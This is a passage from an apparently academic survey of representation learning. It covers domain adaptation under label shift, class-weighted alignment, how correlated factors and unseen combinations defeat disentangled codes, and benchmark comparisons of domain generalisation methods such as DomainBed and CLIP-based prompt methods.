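Removing most of the difference between the groups raised the summed error by 0.02. The last step raised the error by another 0.065 but barely made the predictions more equal. The theorem doesn't require that increase, so the adversary probably caused it by disrupting the training.

### Domains that do not overlap

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the error rises because the encoder discards information. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the label is positive whenever x₂ is positive. This rule holds in both domains, but the domains contain different inputs.

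| Domain | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Source | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Target | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Target | Negative | Negative | Negative |

An encoder that keeps only x₂ solves the problem, but one that keeps only x₁ does just as well in training. Its codes have the same distribution in both domains, and the rule "positive when x₁ is negative" is always right on the source, though always wrong on the target. Since the domains share no inputs, nothing in the training data favours one encoder over the other.

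The encoder that drops x₂ merges inputs with different labels, and the mixture differs between domains. The label therefore depends on the code differently in each domain, although it depends on the input in the same way. An invertible encoder avoids this, but it cannot make separate domains overlap. Johansson and colleagues bound the target error by the sum of three terms:

- The source error, with more weight on codes that are common in the target.
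- A penalty for target codes that fall where source codes are rare.
- The extra target error due to information the encoder discarded.

We can estimate the first two during training but not the third, which is zero for an invertible encoder. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that it grows as the encoder becomes less invertible, which would justify adding a reconstruction loss. This justification is weaker than it seems for the loss in Domain Separation Networks, because the style code can supply whatever the content code lacks.

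The penalty in the second term only requires source codes to cover the target codes, not to match their distribution, and forcing the two distributions to be equal can do harm. To test this, Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as both source and target but removed more and more digit classes from the target. Ordinary training on the source should do well here, since the source covers every type of image in the target. Adversarial alignment did steadily worse as more classes were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, which blends the digits into photographs, alignment helped at first but ended up no better than training on the source alone.

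They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its codes with target labels. The new classifiers did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The codes had kept the information about the digits, so the errors in this experiment came mostly from target digits whose codes fell in regions that the source classifier assigned to other digits.

### Aligning within each class

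One response to these results is to align the domains class by class. The codes for sevens, for example, should have the same distribution in both domains, even if sevens are more common in one. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this condition generalized label shift in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. A perfect class code satisfies it. They proved that under this condition, the sum of a classifier's source and target errors is at most twice its highest error rate on any single source class.

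Luo and Ren (2024) proved in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that, under label shift, a representation generally cannot satisfy both this condition and full invariance. In the earlier example, let a be the distribution of codes for positives and b the distribution for negatives, the same in both domains. The source codes have the distribution 0.5a + 0.5b and the target codes 0.9a + 0.1b. These differ by 0.4(a − b), which is zero only if a = b, in which case the code contains no information about the class.

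Without target labels, a model cannot directly compare each class across the source and target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each source class by its share of the target divided by its share of the source. In the example, positives get a weight of 1.8 and negatives 0.2. This makes the weighted source 90% positive, like the target, before the adversary compares the two.

The weights come from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose it is right for 90% of each class in the source. Correctly classified positives then make up 0.45 of the source, and negatives that it takes for positives make up 0.05. If it labels 82% of the target positive, the weights have to satisfy

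0.45 w₊ + 0.05 w₋ = 0.82

0.05 w₊ + 0.45 w₋ = 0.18

The solution is w₊ = 1.8 and w₋ = 0.2, as it should be.

This calculation assumes that the equations have a single solution and that the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains. The second assumption holds if the classes are already aligned, but the method needs the weights to align them, which makes it circular. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the estimate stays the same once training has converged, but not that it converges to the true weights.

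Even the true weights do not always align the classes. Matching the weighted source to the target guarantees alignment if each class occupies its own region of the code space and that region is the same in both domains. The swapped classes in Zhao and colleagues' example violate this condition. Both classes are equally common in that example, so both weights are 1 and weighting does not correct the bad alignment.

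### How well the corrections work

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the weights on transfer between MNIST and USPS, and on Visda, where a model learns from synthetic images and is tested on real ones. For the uneven versions, they kept only 30% of the source examples in half of the classes. The table shows target accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Digits | Digits, uneven | Visda | Visda, uneven |
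|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 77.2 | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 93.2 | 83.2 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| With estimated weights | 94.9 | 92.5 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| With true weights | 95.3 | 94.5 | 64.2 | 62.1 |

The weights helped most where the class frequencies differed most. On 100 further digit tasks with random subsets of the classes, they improved on plain gradient reversal on every one, by 6.6 points on average. Nearly all the benefit on the uneven digits came from weighting the alignment loss, since weighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to just 84.5%.

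Plain alignment beat training on the source alone even with uneven classes. One reason may be that the codes were not very invariant. If all ten digits were equally common originally, then with perfectly invariant codes the source and target errors would sum to at least 0.27 on the uneven digits. The target error was only 0.17, so either the source error was at least 0.10 or the codes still differed between the domains. The figures are also optimistic, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

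*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is a larger and stricter test. It compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, including images, text and tables, and used only source data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The methods often beat source-only training when there was no label shift, but most did worse than it under severe label shift. These included methods that don't align domains, so invariance cannot be the only cause. The weighted methods of Tachet des Combes and colleagues did better than their unweighted versions but often still did worse than source-only training. Source-only training was also a stronger baseline in this test, partly because every image model was trained with heavy augmentation.

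Two simple corrections worked better. One is to balance the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target. The other is to adjust the finished classifier by multiplying each class probability by the estimated share of that class in the target, then rescaling. If a classifier trained on balanced data gives an image a 40% chance of being positive and 90% of the target is positive, the adjusted chance is

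0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. No adaptation method was best in every case. On text, training on the source alone and adjusting the classifier worked best overall.

Luo and Ren explain that an adjustment outside the encoder is necessary because an encoder can change the codes of the sevens but not how common sevens are. They proved that the weighted source error equals the target error when the classes are aligned and the weights are correct. They also proved that, under a condition on the divergences, any domain information left within a class forces the labelling rules of the two domains to differ. The quantity in their bound is the conditional measure of leakage, with the class as the content and the domain as the style,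 so the information to remove is what the code adds about the domain once the class is known.

### When the labelling rule changes too

Recent theory covers more than shifts in class frequencies. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) bounds the target error by the source error plus measures of change in the inputs and the labelling rule, and allows the same input to have different labels. Measuring a change in the labelling rule still requires target labels.

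*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) gives a lower bound on the target error for codes that keep only the information about target labels that a given reference variable can explain. For example, if that variable leaves half a bit of uncertainty about whether a building is damaged, the error is at least 11%, because a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 11% has an entropy of half a bit. Unlike the lower bounds above, this one applies to the target error alone, so accepting more errors on the source does not reduce it.

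Class weights also fail when the target contains a class that the source lacks, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends the error bounds of Tachet des Combes and colleagues to domains with different sets of classes.

With several source domains, a model can learn which parts of the code change and how. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model must also distinguish the label's causes from its effects, even if it has recovered all the variables relevant to the label. When only the class frequencies change, the effects keep the same distribution within each class, and a model can use this to work out the target labels as long as it hasn't mixed the effects with the causes. The method therefore divides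 the relevant code into the label's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains a classifier without relying on alignment. It estimates a labelling rule for each source domain and trains the classifier to do well under any mixture of these rules and under small changes to the target inputs. It reports substantially better results than existing methods, but the guarantee depends on the target's rule resembling some mixture of the sources' rules.

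## Does the split survive correlated factors and new combinations?

One reason to split an input into content and style is to handle new pairings of the two, such as a digit in a colour it rarely had in training. But the pairings in the training data affect the split. If most sevens are green, a model can fit the data better by mixing digit and colour in its codes. If no sevens are green, the encoder and decoder may fail on green sevens even if the codes separate digit and colour perfectly.

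### Why correlation rewards mixed codes

Suppose a collection contains only threes and sevens, each in green or orange:

| | Green | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 45% | 5% |
| Three | 5% | 45% |

A variational autoencoder assumes that its code entries are independent. If one entry represents the digit and another the colour, the model assigns equal probability to all four combinations, so specifying one takes 2 bits. Two of the combinations are rare, and a model that captured this would need only 1.47 bits on average.

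A model can reach 1.47 bits by using 1 bit for the digit and 0.47 for a second entry that records whether the digit has its usual colour. This entry is independent of the digit, as the model assumes, because 90% of sevens and 90% of threes have their usual colour. But the entry is no longer a colour code, because it changes when a green 7 becomes a green 3.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the model's code entries are independent, the model can fit the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. Whereas a solution that separates independent factors is one of infinitely many that fit equally well, one that separates correlated factors fits worse than the mixed ones, so training moves the model away from it. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues avoids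 this problem because it lets style depend on content.

### Mixed codes in practice

Träuble and colleagues then trained 2,880 unsupervised models on images in which one pair of factors was correlated. They used the same six kinds of variational autoencoder as Locatello and colleagues. The table shows how hard it was to separate the two correlated factors in the codes, with higher scores meaning more mixing. The last column gives the typical score for other pairs of factors under the strongest correlation.

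| Correlated pair | Strong | Medium | Weak | None | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Simple shapes: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm: its two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on the 3D scenes and much smaller on the other two datasets. Standard disentanglement metrics, which average over all factors, did not reveal it.

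In the best-separated model trained on strongly correlated 3D scenes, one code entry changed size and angle together, and another changed them in opposite directions. This is expected because the sum and difference of two Gaussian variables with equal variances are independent even when the variables have a correlation of 0.8, so a model with independent entries can encode the sum and difference instead of the original variables.

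A few labels can undo much of this mixing. The researchers found the two mixed entries, fitted a linear regression from them to the true size and angle, and replaced the entries with the predictions. Under the strongest correlation, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images and to 0.15 with 10,000. Under the medium correlation, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with 100 labels, about the level of the other pairs. This linear correction can fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour, or when more than two entries are mixed.

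Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor also helped, although the differing factor was not labelled. Many of the models separated the factors perfectly, even though the factors were still correlated in the pairs.

The model that had mixed size and angle in its codes could still reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination that never occurred in its training data. Its codes for these images extended the grid formed by the codes for familiar images. This suggests that a model does not always need separate entries for each factor to handle new combinations, though the evidence comes mainly from inspecting individual models.

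### Independence given the label

If content and style are correlated, forcing their codes to be independent removes information from at least one of them. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this using two factors, s₁ and s₂, with a correlation of 0.8. The model received a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂, and had to estimate both factors. The table shows how much variance the model explained on correlated data, as in training, and on uncorrelated data.

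| Objective | Correlated | Uncorrelated | Estimate of s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ |
| Independent codes | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ |
| Conditionally independent codes | 90.9% | 90.9% | x₁ |

The model trained only on prediction error uses x₂ to correct the noise in x₁, which helps as long as the correlation lasts. Requiring independent codes makes the model subtract part of x₂, and it then does badly even on data like those in training. The third objective requires the codes to be independent once either true factor is known:

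I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

This allows the dependence that comes from the factors and removes the rest, much like the conditional measure of leakage. It lowers accuracy on correlated data by one percentage point, but accuracy no longer depends on the correlation.

To apply this to images, Funke and colleagues take the training images that share one label, such as smiling faces. They swap the other codes among these images and train a discriminator to tell the swapped combinations from the originals. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

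They tested the method on celebrity portraits, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary classifier misjudged 49% of the men who were not smiling, while the conditional method misjudged 25%. The model with fully independent codes seemed to do well when the correlation was reversed but did poorly on new portraits with the original correlation.

The method needs factor labels for some images and works only with categorical factors. Someone also has to know which correlations the model should ignore, since some are reliable and useful. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts the idea to agents that learn by trial and error and reports better performance when correlations change.

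### Possible combinations instead of independent ones

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaced independence with a weaker requirement that needs no labels. Each value that a code entry takes should occur at least occasionally with every value of the other entries. For example, cows stand on grass far more often than on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

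The loss measures gaps in the set of codes. For each pair of code entries, it combines their observed values in every possible way, measures how far each combination is from the nearest actual code, and takes the largest distance. It then adds up these distances over all pairs. A model could avoid gaps by giving every image the same code, so it must also reconstruct its input.

Suppose slant and brightness both range from 0 to 1 and are strongly correlated, but every combination occurs occasionally. If the codes are slant and brightness themselves, they fill a square and the loss is near zero. If the codes are instead the sum and difference of the two, each divided by √2, they fill the same square turned by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around this turned square has four empty corners, each 0.5 away from the nearest code, so the loss is higher for this mixture however strong the correlation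 is.

This argument applies only to factors with a limited range, because the range of a Gaussian variable has no corners. It also fails for the threes and sevens above, where the entries "which digit" and "usual colour or not" occur in all four combinations and so would satisfy the loss.

The next table shows DCI disentanglement, out of 100, on test images with uncorrelated factors. The β-VAE is the method of Higgins and colleagues.

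| Training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes, no correlation | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| 3D scenes, three correlated pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| 3D scenes, one factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |
| Simple shapes, one factor correlated with all others | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Robot arm, one factor correlated with all others | 11.8 | 16.1 |

The loss helped on all three datasets, but the factors remained badly mixed on simple shapes and the robot arm. Better separation also made the factors easier to predict when correlations changed, and the gains were largest when the correlations changed most. Roth and colleagues found that models with smaller gaps in their training codes tended to score higher on disentanglement. Measuring the gaps requires no labels, so it could help people choose among trained models.

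When a combination is entirely missing from training, the requirement no longer holds. The correct codes would then have a gap, and the loss would push the model to close it.

### Testing combinations left out of training

Higgins and colleagues took their early results on simple shapes as evidence that separated factors help with combinations left out of training. A later model drew a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling, a combination it had not been trained on. But Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that it was unclear exactly which images such studies had left out. The studies also had not shown that models with mixed codes would do worse.

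Their own study used three tests of increasing difficulty. On simple shapes, the tests were as follows:

| Test | Missing from training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | Small ellipses in one corner, within one range of angles | Models succeeded |
| A whole range | All squares in the right half of the image | Models failed |
| New values | All shapes in the right half | Models failed |

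The narrow combination was one of 243, so the training set still contained many similar images. In the second test, the training images showed squares on the left and other shapes on the right. A model that could combine shape and position should have been able to draw a square on the right.

None of the models could draw the new combinations correctly, whether or not their codes were well separated. Models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with better-separated codes drew a familiar shape there, such as an ellipse.

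None of the trained encoders separated the factors perfectly, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. It had a lower reconstruction loss than the full models but still failed to generate the missing combination. Results on 3D scenes were similar.

Training on reconstruction may do too little to make the models learn how factors combine, so a further task had the model redraw one image using a feature of another, following an instruction such as "take the shape from the second". This produced highly separated codes, but the reconstruction loss still rose from 50 on training images to 346 when a whole range was missing from training. It did not rise when only the narrow combination was missing.

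### Chance accuracy on familiar features

Poor drawings could come from the decoder alone, so Mahon and colleagues tested the codes directly. They left out all images with a particular combination of shape and size, trained a model on the rest, and trained a small classifier to read shape and size from the model's codes. The next table compares scores on the missing combinations and on an ordinary random test set. A score of 0 means chance or worse, and 100 means perfect. An answer counts as correct only if both shape and size are right.

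| Method | Simple shapes: new | Ordinary | 3D scenes: new | Ordinary | Robot arm: new | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, no labels | 0.0 | 89.4 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 2.3 | 91.3 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 0.0 | 48.5 | 30.3 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| MTD, full labels | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.4 |

A nearly perfect score on ordinary test images is therefore a poor predictor of performance on new combinations. Some single features were exceptions. On the robot arm images, the β-VAE scored 90.5 for shape on ordinary images and 89.0 on new combinations, but its score for size fell to 3.7 on new combinations.

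Some of the errors may have come from the classifier, which could have learned that a certain size never occurs with a certain shape. The researchers checked this with linear classifiers, which cannot easily learn such a rule, and these usually did even worse. But linear classifiers also predict less accurately from the codes in general, so the check is inconclusive.

In contrast to the earlier study, Mahon and colleagues found that better disentanglement was correlated with better results on new combinations. One of their new metrics had a correlation of 0.85 with these results, compared with 0.49 for the standard DCI score. Most of the variation came from the 3D scenes, because scores on the other datasets were nearly all close to zero. Separation may well help, but on new combinations even the best method in the table lost about two thirds of its ordinary score.

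### Encoder errors and decoder errors

A model can fail on a green 7 because the encoder gives it the wrong code or because the decoder cannot produce the image from the right code. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the codes of models that had separated the factors almost perfectly in training. On simple shapes and 3D scenes, the codes for combinations missing from training shifted towards those for familiar combinations. For example, a square on the right could get the code of an ellipse on the right. The shift was smaller on images of the robot arm.

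They then tested encoders without relying on a decoder's mistakes. An encoder trained with labels to output the true factor values made the same kind of error. In another test, they trained a full model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The decoder could already draw the missing combinations, but the encoder still failed to produce the right codes for them. Since a decoder that receives the true factor values can also fail, both networks have to generalise for the model to work.

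The distinction also matters when another model uses the codes. Suppose an encoder is trained on digits in every colour, and a classifier is trained on its codes for green digits only. An orange digit is then new to the classifier but not to the encoder. If the encoder wasn't trained on orange digits either, its code may be wrong before it reaches the classifier.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), Dittadi and others trained 1,080 models on simulated images of a robot and found that disentanglement was a good guide to how well later predictors did on new data. Dittadi (2022) is more cautious in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, reporting that disentanglement helps such predictors only if the images stay within the encoder's training range and the codes are perfectly separated. For networks that control the robot,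 the benefit was negligible.

### Where models do succeed

One favourable result comes from the spatial broadcast decoder, which Watters and colleagues introduced in 2019. This decoder copies the whole code to every pixel position, appends that position's coordinates, and computes the pixel from both, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch where each pixel is.

Montero and colleagues confirmed that this helps in a simple case. They trained a model on circles everywhere except in the middle of the image, and it encoded circles in the middle correctly. But when they trained the same type of model on triangles and squares, leaving out only squares in the middle, it neither encoded nor drew those squares correctly.

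Models with ordinary decoders succeeded when the two factors affected different parts of the image. They could combine floor and wall colours that had not appeared together in training, and an object on the robot arm with a new background colour. A network can learn the floor and wall pixels separately, so a new combination of colours requires no further learning. Shape and position, by contrast, jointly determine the same pixels.

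The researchers conclude that new combinations are hard because of this interaction. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a circle's horizontal and vertical positions also determine the same pixels, and the spatial broadcast decoder handled those. Most of the failures involved shape. The researchers wondered whether this was because shape is a category rather than a quantity, but a model with separate discrete codes also failed, as did a model designed to learn how factors transform an image.

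### The bump experiment

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task to find out what goes wrong inside a decoder. A network receives x and y coordinates and has to draw a blurred spot, or bump, at that position in an otherwise empty image. The coordinates enter through separate inputs, so they are perfectly separated without relying on an encoder.

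The training positions form a square frame with a hole in the middle. Every x and every y occurs in training, but the combinations inside the hole do not. In other versions, the missing region is in a corner.

The network learned to draw bumps in the frame but failed in most of the hole. When given a position there, it drew several bumps at positions seen in training. Its output was roughly the sum of two averages, one over training images with the right x and one over those with the right y. For the centre of the image, the training positions with the right x lie above and below the hole, and those with the right y lie to its left and right.

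Liang and colleagues describe this as a rule for how strongly each training image contributes:

k = kₓ + k_y − kₓk_y

Here kₓ is 1 if the training image has the requested x and 0 otherwise, and k_y is defined the same way for y. The total k is 1 if either coordinate matches, which is an "or" rule, but drawing the bump correctly requires an "and" rule, since only one position has both the right x and the right y.

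Whether the network received each coordinate as a single number or as a long vector made little difference. This weakens the suggestion in *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) that earlier models failed because they used one number per factor, although that work concerns codes that a model learns for itself.

### How the factors mix again

The researchers also measured how well each layer kept the coordinates apart. Let gₓₓ be the squared size of the change in a layer's output when x increases slightly, and g_yy the same for y. Let gₓ_y be the dot product of the two changes. The score is

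1 − |gₓ_y| / (gₓₓ + g_yy)

If x and y change the layer in orthogonal directions, the dot product is zero and the score is 1. If they change it in exactly the same way, all three quantities are equal and the score is 0.5, the lowest possible. Timilsina and colleagues base their orthogonality penalty on the same kind of dot product, but apply it to the final image.

The score started high and fell from layer to layer. It fell especially sharply in shallow networks that received each coordinate as a single number. Linear probes also read the coordinates less accurately from later layers. The layers stretched and compressed the space of positions unevenly, most of all in and around the missing region.

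Liang and colleagues attribute this to the way a network expands a few numbers into an image. The loss is computed only at the training positions, so even when x and y are separate at the input, later layers can mix them in any way that reproduces the training images.

### Drawing each factor separately

Both remedies make the network represent each coordinate as its own image. For example, x = 14 becomes a vertical stripe through column 14, y = 14 becomes a horizontal stripe through row 14, and the bump belongs where the stripes cross.

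The first remedy changes the network so that each possible value of x or y gets its own N by N grid of numbers, where N is the image width. Without restrictions, these grids can still store memorised images. Two penalties prevent this by making each grid a combination of very few row and column patterns, and by making those patterns smooth. A stripe is the simplest case, since it repeats one pattern in every row.

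With both penalties, the network learned stripes and could draw bumps in the missing region, even when that region was in a corner. Without the penalties, it had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on missing ones, so a better fit to the training data again did not mean better generalisation.

The second remedy leaves the network unchanged and adds pictures of stripes to the training data. For these, one coordinate has its usual value and the other is set to −1, meaning "none". After training on stripes alone, the network produced a cross when given a new pair of coordinates. It had learned to add the two stripes, but nothing in the training data required it to keep only the area where they cross.

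The network learned to do that from a small number of bumps, all outside the missing region. The step is easy to learn. If each stripe has a brightness of 1, the crossing has a brightness of 2, so subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing.

Adding stripes to the training data also greatly reduced the number of images needed. To place 90% of bumps correctly, a network trained only on bumps needed a number of images that grew roughly as N³. A network trained on both needed only about 2N stripes and 7N bumps, so doubling the image width doubled the data requirement instead of multiplying it by about eight.

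It is less clear how to apply this to real images, because someone has to know the factors in advance and be able to show each one alone. A stripe shows x without y, but there is no obvious picture of a square with no position or a smile with no face. Liang and colleagues say that their remedies are unlikely to work for every kind of interaction and that they have not yet tested them on standard datasets.

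### Which decoders can combine factors

Whether a decoder can produce a new combination depends on how its structure allows factors to interact. Suppose each pixel is a sum of a part that depends on content and a part that depends on style:

g(c, s) = a(c) + b(s)

Three combinations then determine a fourth:

g(c₂, s₂) = g(c₂, s₁) + g(c₁, s₂) − g(c₁, s₁)

If a decoder of this form produces the correct values for the three terms on the right-hand side, its value for the term on the left must also be correct. A room with separate floor and wall colours has this structure, since each pixel belongs to either the floor or the wall. This would explain why models handled new colour combinations so easily.

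A bump does not have this structure. Its brightness at each pixel is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe. Suppose a pixel has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 in the three familiar combinations, in this order:

| | First y | Second y |
|---|---|---|
| First x | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second x | 0.3 | ? |

A decoder that can only add the two parts would give 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the missing value. The correct value is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.6, which a decoder that multiplies them would give. The colour of a digit on a black background is also a product, because each pixel is the strength of the pen stroke times the colour of the ink. Tenenbaum and Freeman's bilinear models used such products and could already translate content into a style it had not appeared in.

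Neither rule works for moving a square across an image. A decoder that drew each shape once and then shifted it could combine shape and position by design. The spatial broadcast decoder makes this easier to learn but does not require it, which may be why it succeeded with circles alone and failed with two shapes. But a fixed structure has to match the data. For example, a decoder that adds the parts of a scene together cannot correctly draw one object in front of another.

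A suitable decoder could also make up for an encoder that handles new combinations poorly. One could search for the pair of content and style codes from which the decoder best reproduces the image, as Shrestha and Fu do for translation, instead of using the encoder's output. This works only if no other pair reproduces the image equally well.

### Larger models and recent evidence

Similar failures occur in diffusion models. Liang and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which a small diffusion model guided towards a missing position also drew several familiar bumps. They also cite Kamb and Ganguli (2024), who found that diffusion models can produce new images by joining local patches from their training images. Such a model can make a picture that is new as a whole without having separated content from style.

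More varied training data may reduce the need for separated codes. Montero and colleagues mention studies of language and simulated agents in which networks handled new combinations after sufficiently rich training, whether or not their codes were separated. Large image generators are therefore hard to interpret as evidence. One that draws a microscope in an unusual style may have trained on many similar combinations, so a fair test would need a record of which combinations were missing from the training data.

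Recent work still treats the role of disentanglement in generalising to new combinations as unsettled. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes evidence that even suitable representations are not enough, because networks memorise examples or rely on shortcuts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also describes the link between disentanglement and generalisation as unclear. It uses codes that explicitly bind each value to its role, such as "yellow" to "colour", and adds operations that retrieve and transform these pairs, so both the code and the computations that use it are structured.

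## Do methods that split off domain information do better on unseen domains?

An entirely new domain is a harder test than a new combination of familiar factors. The recovery theorems do not cover, for example, a model trained on photographs and paintings and then tested on sketches. Researchers hope that a model that learns to ignore the differences between photographs and paintings will also ignore what is new about sketches. In the most careful comparison, methods designed to do this did little better than ordinary training. Pretraining on large and varied collections of images has helped much more.

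### Leaving one domain out

The usual test leaves one domain out of training. With PACS, for example, researchers train a model on the labelled photographs, paintings and cartoons and measure its accuracy on the sketches. They then leave out each of the other domains in turn and average the four results. This is stricter than domain adaptation, where the model also trains on unlabelled images from the target domain.

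Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, used PACS and four other common collections:

| Collection | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four existing photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,558 | 65 |
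| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras in four places | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Sketches, clip art, paintings, photographs, infographics, quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

Removing domain information means something different in each of these datasets. In PACS it mostly means ignoring the drawing medium, while in TerraIncognita it means ignoring the camera's location.

### Which data choose the settings

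Every method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty or the number of training steps, and someone has to use some data to choose them. The choice of data can decide which method wins. Suppose methods A and B each have a weak and a strong setting, with these accuracies in per cent:

| | New images from the training domains | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 95 | 70 |
| A, strong | 93 | 78 |
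| B, weak | 96 | 74 |
| B, strong | 92 | 76 |

If researchers choose settings by performance on the training domains, they will pick the weak setting for both methods, and B will beat A by 74 to 70. If they choose by performance on labelled sketches, they will pick the strong setting for both, and A will beat B by 78 to 76. Nobody would have those labels for a truly unseen domain, although Domain Separation Networks used some labels from its target domain to choose its settings.

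A compromise is to leave out one training domain at a time, for example by training on photographs and paintings and checking on cartoons. This favours settings that carry over to a new domain, and it doesn't use the sketches, which are kept for the final test. However, it takes several times as much training, and each trial model is trained on fewer domains than the final one.

Even a single author may use several rules. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, left out one domain at a time on PACS and coloured digits. For tissue slides and satellite images, he used a ready-made validation set from outside the training distribution, and for a later method he used images from the training domains. Each rule is defensible, but scores obtained under different rules are not comparable.

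### DomainBed and WILDS

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, software for comparing methods under the same conditions. They ran fourteen methods on seven image datasets, trying twenty random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. They also compared three ways of choosing settings: using data from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using the test domain as a best case. They argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

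Their main finding was that no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, once they had tuned ordinary training as carefully as the rest. The result is old and covers older methods, but it still influences the field. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls it pivotal and cites it as the reason for a similar study of models that combine several kinds of input.

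Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS in the same year, with ten datasets that have real-world shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or animal photographs from a new camera. Models trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the new domains than on familiar ones. Existing methods for handling such shifts, including ones that align domains, did not close the gap.

Later papers report larger gains than those in DomainBed. Cheng and colleagues list the following averages over the five collections in the table above, all for ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other images.

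| Method | Main idea | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 63.9% |
| Gradient reversal (2016) | Remove domain information | 62.6% |
| SagNet (2021) | Separate content from style | 64.2% |
| SAGM (2023) | Find weights that tolerate small changes | 66.1% |
| RES (2024) | Alter the training images | 67.9% |
| SMOS (2024) | Learn domain-invariant features | 68.3% |

Gradient reversal did slightly worse than ordinary training. One possible reason is label shift, since exact alignment forces errors when class frequencies differ between domains. SagNet did slightly better than ordinary training on average, but the differences on some datasets were larger and went in both directions. It scored 48.6% on TerraIncognita, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training, but 40.3% on DomainNet, compared with 43.8%. Ordinary training's TerraIncognita result has a spread of 1.8 points, so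 SagNet's lead there could partly be due to chance.

The newest methods in the table lead ordinary training by about four points. SMOS, which learns invariant features, and RES, which alters the training images, gain nearly the same amount, so the table doesn't support separation over other explanations for the lead. The table also combines results from different papers. Finding out how much of the lead is real would require tuning all of these methods in the same way, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did for the older ones.

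### Separating domains with language

Cheng and colleagues begin with CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. It can classify a picture by comparing its code with the codes of phrases such as "a photo of a horse". Their method, PADG, leaves CLIP's weights fixed and trains prompts, which are extra vectors added to the networks' inputs. It has five parts:

1. A language model, GPT-3, describes how each class looks in each domain and then summarises what the domains have in common. A horse keeps its body shape, for example, but not its colour or background.
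2. Training adjusts the text prompts to classify the source images while keeping each class's code close to the code of its summary.
3. One set of image prompts learns to predict the class while hiding the domain, and another set learns to predict the domain.
4. The method changes the style of the image features in whatever way most confuses the classifier, and trains the class prompts to give the same code as before. As in MUNIT, style here means the average and spread of each feature.
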